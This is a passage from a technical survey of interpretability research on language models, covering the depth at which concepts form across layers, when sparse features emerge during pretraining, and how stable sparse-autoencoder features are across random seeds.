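Causal evidence supports the claim that late layers prepare the output. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters problems such as "Four months from January is". They steered the models in two ways at every layer. The first pushed the representation of a word in the question towards that of another word, for example from January towards March. The second pushed the representation of the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, from one predicted month towards another.

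Changing the question's words had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the prediction in roughly the last third. This fits the idea that models first process the input and then form the prediction. However, the two kinds of steering act on different tokens. After two thirds of the layers, the information from "January" has probably already reached the last token, so editing "January" later can't do much. The switch therefore reflects when information moves between tokens as well as what the layers do with it, and it was found on a single kind of problem with twelve possible answers.

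### Word meaning comes early

The common picture fits less well when the concept is the meaning of a single word. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, very short texts such as "An apple" and trained probes to predict properties that people had listed for the object, such as whether it is edible. He then tested relations between two things, such as whether a tractor is likely to be on a farm or whether a deer would eat a leaf. Finally, he tested analogies, where the probe had to distinguish "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from a version with the last two nouns swapped.

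| What the probe predicts | Layers where it did best (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Properties of one object | 2–7 |
| Relations between two objects | 8–12 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | 10–15 |

The order fits the idea that abstraction increases with depth, but the positions are surprising. Edibility is about meaning, not word form, yet it was easiest to read in the first quarter of the model. It was less clear in the token embeddings, so the first layers contribute something, perhaps by joining words that the tokeniser had split. It became harder to read through the middle layers, then easier again near the end.

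Depth also depended on how far back in the text the information was. When Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activations at the last word, the probes still worked, but their best layers moved deeper, even though the objects and relations were no more abstract. So a deep peak can mean that the model is carrying information from earlier in the text, without much further processing.

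In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. Bogdan suggests that large models may have two overlapping hierarchies, or may use information from the wider text to update what they computed earlier, but he calls both ideas speculation. He attributes the second peak to scale, but the larger model, unlike the smaller one, also had instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so comparing the two models can't show which difference caused the peak.

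### Measuring formation layer by layer

Bogdan's double peak could be peculiar to one model. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry looked for the same pattern in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of texts, with only one text in each pair expressing the concept. Henry ran the texts through each model and calculated three quantities at every layer.

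Separation is the distance between the average activations of the two groups, divided by how spread out each group is:

S = ‖mean A − mean B‖ / √(½(V_A + V_B))

V_A and V_B are the total variances within the groups. If the averages are 6 apart and both variances are 9, S is 6/3 = 2. If the next layer doubles every distance, the averages are 12 apart, but both variances are 36, so S is still 2. Because of the division, a general growth in activations does not look like the formation of a concept.

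Coherence is the share of the total variance across both groups that lies along the axis of greatest variance. A high value means that the activations vary mostly in one direction. That direction may reflect something other than the concept, such as sentence length, so coherence is informative only alongside separation. Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after averaging over three neighbouring layers to reduce noise. It is positive where the two groups are moving apart.

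Henry defines a Concept Allocation Zone as the stretch of layers around a peak in separation, from the low point before it to the low point after it. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, causation had a faint peak at layer 1, a strong one at layer 4 and another at layer 23, so a researcher who used only the highest peak would miss the other two.

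The method assigns every layer to some zone, so it is not a finding that zones extend over many layers. If separation has only one peak, the zone covers the whole model. The number of zones also depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent of the maximum separation raised the total number of zones for the seven concepts from 7 to 10. The study does support the claims that separation often rises, falls and rises again, and that a concept's directions at the shallow and deep peaks are quite different. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts.

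### Seven predictions and a second version

Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the data confirmed none of them.

| Prediction | Verdict in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept works best in the middle of its zone | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory, with too few concepts for a test |
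| The late loss of separation depends on the output vocabulary | Not testable, because it assumed one peak per concept |
| Zones at similar depths match across models | Deferred to later work |
| Shallow peaks reflect words and deep peaks reflect composed meaning | Not supported |
| Having several peaks depends on a model's architecture, not its size | Indeterminate |

The prediction about words and composed meaning is the closest to the common picture, but a narrow test didn't support it. If the prediction were true, a concept's direction should resemble the embeddings of associated words, such as "reliable" or "dubious" for credibility, more at a shallow peak than at a deep one. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both. An early layer could still depend on particular words without its direction pointing towards any one word's embedding, but the result is a reason not to assume that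 a shallow peak is about vocabulary.

Version 1 of the paper, from May 2026, reported a similar order of concepts in all 26 models examined, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order and the average order. Version 2, from August, withdraws this claim. A new calculation on 29 models gave a median of 0.05, with 17 models above zero and 12 below. The result depends on which peak counts as a concept's main one. Ranking the peaks by a combined score that includes their width and coherence gives 0.05, while taking the highest peak gives 0.43. A follow-up by Henry with 17 concepts and 28 models found 0.40. A moderate common order probably exists, but it is too weak to predict where a concept will peak in a new model.

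Some individual results also changed considerably between versions 1 and 2. The main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, moved from layer 29 to layer 45 after the data were rebuilt. Version 2 also drops the claim that models switch abruptly from the shallow representation to the deep one, and lowers the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.20.

Henry acknowledges a circularity in the causal evidence. The method finds the direction that separates two groups, removes it, and then checks whether the groups are less separate. They must be less separate at the layer where the direction is removed, so only the effect that persists to the final layer is informative. A small test on behaviour avoided this problem by comparing removal at a peak layer with removal at matched control layers, and found no difference beyond chance. A peak in separation therefore shows where a concept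 is easy to read, but there is so far no good evidence that it also shows where the model relies on the concept most.

### When the answer becomes readable as a word

Another way to study the depth at which a concept forms is to translate each layer's activations into words. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the final step that turns the last layer's output into word predictions. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary, roughly as if the model had stopped at that layer.

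Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, used the logit lens on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, he looked for the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten predictions. For most models and most questions, the token was not in the top ten at any layer before the last. He calls this "late crystallization". As a control, he also had the models label the sentiment of a sentence.

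| Model | Factual answers absent from the top ten before the last layer | Same for sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | Model could not do the task |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | Model could not do the task |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 2.0% |

On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 98.2 per cent. The contrast with sentiment, which is much less clear in Llama, suggests that the delay isn't a general property of word predictions.

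The name is somewhat too strong, because Gao puts answers that enter the top ten at the last layer in the same category as answers that never enter it. Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct option only 22 per cent of the time in the multiple-choice version of the test, so many answers may never enter the top ten. The 85.9 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that appear at the last layer. The shared category also makes it unclear why the figure fell to 37.3 per cent for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Correct answers may surface earlier after tuning, or the tuned model may just rank more of them in the top ten.

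Gao also checked the result with the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, and got almost the same total, 85.7 per cent. But the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9 per cent of questions. At least 11 per cent of questions must therefore have been late with the logit lens but not with the tuned lens, and nearly as many the other way round. The timing of any particular answer thus depends on the lens. The averages imply that the answers that did appear early first appeared at about layer 23 of 28 with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens.

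The logit lens can miss concept directions that exist in early or middle layers, because it detects only information that already points towards the output vector of some word. Imagine a residual stream with three coordinates, where the output vectors of all words use only the first two and the third records whether the text is about France. A probe can read the third coordinate perfectly, but the logit lens can't detect it. A later MLP may respond to the third coordinate by adding the output vector for "Paris", and the answer appears in the lens's ranking only after that. Many concepts that matter for an audit, such as credibility, also have no single word that the lens could look for.

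There is also direct evidence that information about correctness is present well before the final layer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave models a question followed by a possible answer. From 50 questions they computed a difference-in-means direction between correct and wrong answers, then used it to choose among answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA it chose correctly 72 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for picking the most probable answer. On science questions, the best layer was between 56 and 70 per cent of the way through the network in all five models.

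However, the answer was part of the input here, and recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. The true and false answers in TruthfulQA may also differ in style, and a direction could reflect that difference. Armstrong and colleagues tried only layers from about 60 per cent of depth upwards, so their search for the best layer excluded the early ones.

### Following a feature from one layer to the next

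All these studies measure a concept at each layer and compare the results. It would be better to follow a feature through the model. Three things can happen to it between neighbouring layers. It may pass through unchanged, as happens by default in a residual stream. It may combine with other features, so that "doctor" and "she" together activate "female doctor". Or it may become more specialised, as when a broad "illness" feature is replaced by separate features for infections and injuries.

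Zhang and colleagues found that in the outer layers of Qwen3-8B, what a layer adds tends to point the same way as what is already in the residual stream, which suggests that these layers pass on and reinforce existing information. In middle layers, the additions were more often perpendicular or opposed to it, which is consistent with those layers writing something new. In the upper half of the 80-layer Llama, Bogdan found that the attention outputs of neighbouring layers alternated between carrying a lot of information about relations and carrying little. Mostly the same layers carried a lot in different experiments, so neighbouring layers may divide the work between them.

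Following individual SAE features across layers is harder. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 512 at layer 10 is unrelated to feature 512 at layer 11. To match features between layers, one can look for those with similar directions or those active on the same tokens. Both methods assume that the two SAEs divide the activations in the same way.

Using different SAEs at two layers can make concepts appear to change even when the activation stays the same. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) at both layers 10 and 11, and the SAEs have the two dictionaries from the first section's example. The layer 10 SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 2 and 1. The layer 11 SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with strengths of 1.25 each. A researcher who matched concepts by direction would wrongly conclude that one had weakened from 2 to 1.25,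 and that the other had turned by 37 degrees and strengthened from 1 to 1.25.

Specialisation is just as easy to misidentify. A larger dictionary splits features even at a single layer, as with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet, so finding more features at a later layer does not show that the model draws finer distinctions there. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because its layers share one dictionary. AlignSAE's reserved entries avoid it by giving each feature a fixed label, but only for concepts listed in advance.

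A difference-in-means direction needs no matching either, because the same labelled texts define the concept at every layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed such directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.97. A probe made at the start of a zone may therefore work badly at the end, even though the concept is readable at both.

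This rotation doesn't necessarily mean that the early direction has disappeared. Suppose the difference between the two groups is (1, 0) at an early layer, and later layers add (0, 3). The difference is now (1, 3), and its cosine similarity with the original is 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though the first component hasn't changed. Henry also points out that he estimated each layer's direction independently, so the "rotation" is a difference between separate estimates, not an observed movement. The measurements can't show whether the model transforms one representation or builds a second one beside it.

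### What "best layer" means

The best layer a paper reports for a concept is normally the one where a particular method scored highest, among the layers the researchers tried, for particular texts and a particular token position. Changing any of these can change which layer is best. On four models, Henry replaced the texts written by Claude with texts from 14 different language models, and the best layers shifted by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model.

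The best layer also depends on the purpose. In AlignSAE, layer 6 was best for changing the model's answers, but the SAE's reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher there than at layer 0. Henry found that the choice of layer made little difference when removing a concept from older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, because the concept's direction persisted through all the later layers. In these models, removal did the least damage to other abilities near the end. The choice mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. The layer with the highest peak in separation was not reliably the best place to remove a concept in either group of models.

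A better score at some layer does not show that the concept has settled there. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the direction taken just after a zone beat the one from the peak in 69 per cent of 493 comparisons. But when Henry compared these layers with others at a similar depth, they won only 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The improvement came from going deeper, not from anything special about the end of the zone.

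An auditor can reasonably start reading a concept at the best layer, provided that different texts are used to choose the layer and to test it. That layer is not where the concept is stored, and gender may be present elsewhere in the model even if the auditor doesn't find it there. The concept may influence a decision at other layers instead, which is a particular concern for stereotypes. To test this, the auditor has to intervene at several layers and measure the effect on the decision.

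## When in training do concept features appear?

Concepts become identifiable directions within the first 1 per cent of training or only after more than two thirds of it, depending on what researchers measure. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000, where a step is one update of the model's weights.

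### Following one feature through training

One way to find when features appear is to train a separate SAE on every checkpoint and match features between them, as with separate SAEs for different layers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that this matching is error-prone, because SAEs with different random starting points learn partly different features. A feature that looks new may be one that the earlier SAE missed.

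A crosscoder avoids the matching by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints at once. It takes the activations x₁, x₂, … that the checkpoints produce for the same token in the same text, and computes a single list of strengths f from all of them. Each checkpoint t has its own set of directions for turning the strengths back into activations:

f = σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₜ = cₜ + f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + … + fₙdₙₜ

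Here σ sets weak values to zero. Feature 7 keeps the same number at every checkpoint, but its direction d₇ₜ can turn, lengthen or shorten. The direction's length, which is fixed at 1 in an ordinary SAE, shows how far the feature has developed. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, adding its direction worsens the reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty, which multiplies strength by length, pushes the length towards zero. For example, a feature with strength 4 and lengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints contributes 0, 2 and 4 to the reconstructions, so it counts as absent, then half formed, then complete.

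### Two phases in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

Some features existed at step 0, when the weights were still random, and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7 per cent of the way through training. Feature directions also turned sharply at that point, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and turned slowly from then on. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000 was 66 per cent, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

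The date is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and the change could have begun anywhere in that gap. The models also share a training schedule, in which the learning rate (the size of each update) rises until step 1,430. Two Pythia models agreeing on a date is therefore weak evidence that other models would follow the same timetable.

More complex features tended to appear later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked, so they account for only about a tenth of the variation in that step. Simple rules for finding particular kinds of feature gave a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction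 features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, and features that respond to a whole context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Before step 1,000, the model's predictions are already improving quickly. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model soon matched two simple statistics of the training text: how often each token occurs, and how often it follows the token before it. The training loss also approached the level that a model using only these statistics would reach. They propose that training begins with a statistical learning phase, followed by a feature learning phase in which sparse features form in superposition.

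But the first phase probably involves more than word statistics. He et al. trained probes on the last layer of Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512 the probes were almost always right, while probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. So some grammatical information was available before most of the crosscoder's features had formed.

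### Do the features matter for the model's answers?

A growing direction might have no effect on behaviour, so Ge and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each feature contributed to three simple tasks. One was choosing the verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen features ruined performance, and for most tasks keeping only a few dozen restored it. The exception was working out who receives a drink in a sentence about Mary and John, where keeping only the top features was not enough.

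Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used this kind of causal estimate as their main measure in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They studied three models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, choosing checkpoints between which accuracy or activations had changed a lot. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's grammar at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total across the checkpoints.

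Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At about 2 million tokens per step, that is roughly steps 64 to 2,000, a range that includes Ge's turning point. Early features included detectors for word endings such as "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people mattered most at 4 billion tokens, and one for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at the final checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for particular tokens gradually give way to more general ones.

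Two of their features respond to the words "man" and "woman":

| Feature | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", including inside words like "manned" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| "woman" as a singular noun | 55% | 10% | 34% |

The "man" feature's share of 1 per cent means that it hardly mattered for verb agreement at that checkpoint. The model may still have used it for something else, so the feature did not necessarily vanish and return.

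### When the dictionary creates the date

Crosscoders can also give misleading dates for when features appear. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. One feature seemed to disappear just as another appeared, although the model was representing much the same thing throughout. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more such features. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, describes how an L1 penalty can shrink a shared feature unevenly, so that it appears to belong to only one period. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which levels off for strong activations and should reduce this risk.

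They also checked the lengths against probes. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict when the feature would be active. Probes had lower error when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that length tracks how readable a feature is. However, the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the check could not show whether the crosscoder had divided a concept wrongly.

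Training one SAE on the finished model and applying it to earlier checkpoints takes less compute. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this in *The Birth of Knowledge*, using 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and about 26,000 exam questions. Their SAE had only 512 entries, and at most one could be active per question. They kept the entries whose labels passed an automatic check on ten examples and counted how many of these became active at each checkpoint.

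Fewer than 3 per cent of the entries were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose in jumps, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99 per cent. Entries related to physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, while those for history, biology and chemistry were inactive until about step 10,000.

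These dates are much less informative than they look. One entry is active for every question, even at step 0, so a low count means the questions kept activating the same few entries, or ones without a reliable label. The final SAE may also miss a concept whose direction has changed since the earlier checkpoint. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model's features could be reorganising during the dip, but it could equally be a temporary mismatch with the dictionary.

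Their comparison of model sizes has the same weakness. Under 5 per cent of dictionary entries were active in the 160-million-parameter model, and about 95 per cent in the 410-million one. But the team first had to rotate each smaller model's activations to match those of the largest, and one measure of how well they matched also rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards. The jump in active entries may therefore show where the models become similar enough to share a dictionary.

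Sawmya and colleagues also applied SAEs trained on individual layers to the other layers of the finished model. Features from the first layers were active there, mostly inactive in the middle, and partly active again at the end. The researchers suggest that early and late layers both handle details of particular tokens, which would fit the finding that some word meanings are easiest to read early in a model and become clearer again near its end. This pattern would also appear if the middle layers kept the information in different directions.

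### When steering starts to work

A direction can exist before it is useful for changing behaviour. She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, using checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they found directions for six emotions by comparing activations on short scenarios, then added each direction to the activations as the model wrote. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Well before that, the model could write angrily when asked. Fear also became steerable relatively early, but sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded weakly even at the end.

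In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found steerable directions far earlier. They used difference-in-means directions for four character traits in OLMo-3-7B, and some could steer the model after only 0.22 per cent of training. Steering towards "evil" reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked by the end of training. Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model.

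The two studies agree that related concepts become steerable at different times, but the gap between 0.22 and 68 per cent is too large to attribute to anger being a harder concept than evil. The studies used different models, methods of finding directions and steering strengths. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the steering strength to the typical size of the activations, which changes substantially during training, whereas She and colleagues used the same strength at every checkpoint, which could be too weak at one and disruptive at another. A late date for steerability may therefore reflect the intervention more than the concept.

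### Why directions line up at all

For a concept such as gender to have one direction, man − woman should be roughly parallel to king − queen. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this alignment "abstraction" and measure it by the cosine similarity of the two differences. If the differences are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the shared part is 1, the part that depends on context has size 0.5, and the similarity is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The higher the similarity, the better a probe trained on man and woman will work on king and queen.

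Their theory describes how alignment changes while a simplified network learns. The network has no nonlinearities, and its data contain two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. Let νₓ be the strength of the context-dependent part relative to the shared part in the inputs (in squared units, so 0.25 in the example above), and νᵧ the same ratio in the targets the network learns to predict. The final alignment is then

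α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

For instance, if νₓ = 0.39 and νᵧ = 0.08, α is about 0.70. If either ratio is zero, α is 1, so clean targets can compensate for messy inputs and vice versa. Alignment can overshoot its final value during training, and it overshoots more when the initial weights are small. In this theory, then, a concept may have a cleaner direction midway through training than at the end. Experiments on small image networks agreed with the prediction about initial weights and with a second prediction, that deeper networks end up with better alignment.

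The main prediction for real language models concerns nonlinearities such as ReLU. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common types in very wide networks with suitably symmetric data, a nonlinearity can never strengthen a positive alignment and generally weakens it. An extreme case with two neurons shows how:

| Word | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| woman | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
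| king | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| queen | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, man − woman and king − queen are both (2, 2). Afterwards they are (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are perpendicular.

The team tested the prediction on 18 bilingual concepts in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Each was a translation direction such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". When they replaced the nonlinearity in the last MLP with a linear version, alignment rose for every concept, and the average went from 0.207 to 0.242. Probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent, though it fell slightly for French to Spanish.

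This supports the prediction, but the effect on probes is tiny, and the test used a finished model, so it cannot confirm the theory's claims about training. Probes were right 94 per cent of the time even though the differences between individual word pairs mostly pointed in quite different directions, presumably because training on 40 pairs averages out much of what is peculiar to each. So a probe can be very accurate even when the concept is far from a single clean direction.

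### Sudden or gradual?

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a method called SAE-Track, which trains one SAE per checkpoint and starts each from the previous one so that most features keep the same number. This takes much less compute than training each SAE from scratch, though the feature with a given number can still change meaning during training. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens such as "century" were present from the start. Features for concepts such as user authentication, which covers both "authentication" and the code "getRole()", appeared later.

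To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that most strongly activated each feature at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they calculated how similar the activations on these passages were to one another, compared with random passages. For most features, this similarity rose smoothly. A feature's direction continued to drift even after its meaning had settled. Ge and colleagues found that some features took a long time to reach their peak, while others appeared abruptly.

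A count of features above a threshold can jump even when each one grows smoothly, if they all cross the threshold at about the same time. The scale matters too. Growth from step 1,000 to step 5,000 looks gradual on the logarithmic axes that most of these papers use, but it takes up less than 3 per cent of training. The choice of measure has an even larger effect on the date:

| What researchers measured | Model | When |
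|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a trait first works | OLMo-3-7B | 0.22% of training |
| A probe can read whether the subject is plural | Pythia-6.9B | by 0.4% |
| Most crosscoder features begin to form | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | about 0.7% |
| Largest rise in matches with the final SAE | Pythia-12B | 21–28% |
| Steering towards anger first works | CrystalCoder | about 68% |

Probes can detect a concept before the model's answers reflect it. At step 512, the probes of He and colleagues could already read whether a subject was singular or plural in Pythia-6.9B, but the model still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance. The output stage, which turns activations into word predictions, must also be trained, and in Pythia it reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of training. When He and colleagues made this stage train faster in small models, the gap between the probe results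 and the models' answers closed sooner.

The available evidence on when models acquire bias comes from their outputs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked a score for stereotyped answers over checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found that models acquire bias mostly in the earlier part of pretraining. The associations behind those answers could have formed even earlier. No study appears to have followed a sparse feature for a stereotype through training. The closest examples are the "man" and "woman" features in Pythia, which Bayazit and colleagues tested only on grammar.

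## Do sparse features belong to the model or to the method?

Sparse features depend on both, and some depend on the method much more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random numbers each SAE started from. About half of the features in any one SAE reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. An auditor normally has only one SAE, so doesn't know which of its features would reappear in others.

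### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the oldest reason to doubt that sparse features belong to the model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, larger dictionaries had more features for San Francisco. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so it is hard to say which version, if any, is the model's own unit. Features can also be split without a larger dictionary. Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

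Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". An auditor who finds both features can use them together.

Chanin and colleagues focus on a worse problem, which they call absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them. They studied it with spelling, where nobody can dispute whether a word belongs to the category. One feature looked like a detector for tokens that start with "S". It had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of cases it catches. But it was inactive on the token "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead.

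The direction of the "short" feature had a small component along the "starts with S" direction. The feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for "S" as the main "S" feature was, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the team first removed the "S" component, ablating the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" starts with "S", but anyone monitoring only the "S" feature would have missed this.

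The training objective rewards absorption. Suppose a general concept and a specific one have perpendicular directions a and b, both of length 1, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both are present at strength 1, the activation is a + b. If each concept has its own entry, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the specific entry points along a + b instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower when the general feature stays inactive. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

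In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They think their measure undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates.

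This matters for bias because social categories have the same structure. Every actress is a woman, so a feature for women could be inactive on "actress" while the model still represents the person as a woman. This would probably happen with words common enough to have their own features, which are often the words an auditor cares about.

### SAE features and probes as detectors

Chanin and colleagues also compared the best SAE feature for each letter with a probe trained to recognise that letter. No SAE matched the probes. Letter features in SAEs with more active features per token tended to miss fewer cases but give more false alarms. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues also reported that SAE features did not beat simple probes.

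An auditor who has labelled examples of a concept should therefore usually train a probe. But the comparison is little help in deciding whether features belong to the model. The probe is trained on the labels and the SAE is not, so a feature could be a real unit of the model and still match the researcher's category poorly. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to label. The title of a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues recommends this division: *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

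### The same data with a different seed

If features belonged entirely to the model, retraining an SAE should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on an MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

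Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,072 entries on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even when nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

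Gerasimov and colleagues agree that features vary with the seed, but they found that the unstable ones matter less. On average, stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. To compensate for this difference in frequency, the team deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

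Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations of unstable features, but in only 11 per cent of those for stable features. Explanations of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics. GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable from its explanation alone with 88 per cent accuracy. These results are fairly encouraging for finding abstract concepts, though they don't guarantee that any particular feature is stable.

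The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, let several features share a partner, and used the residual stream of a different model. Both studies also use a fairly generous threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in such a large space would be nearly perpendicular, so a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, but matched features can still point in noticeably different directions.

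Stability also depends heavily on the kind of SAE. These are results for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,384 entries and about 60 features active per token:

| Kind of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several sparsity levels at once) | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
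| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

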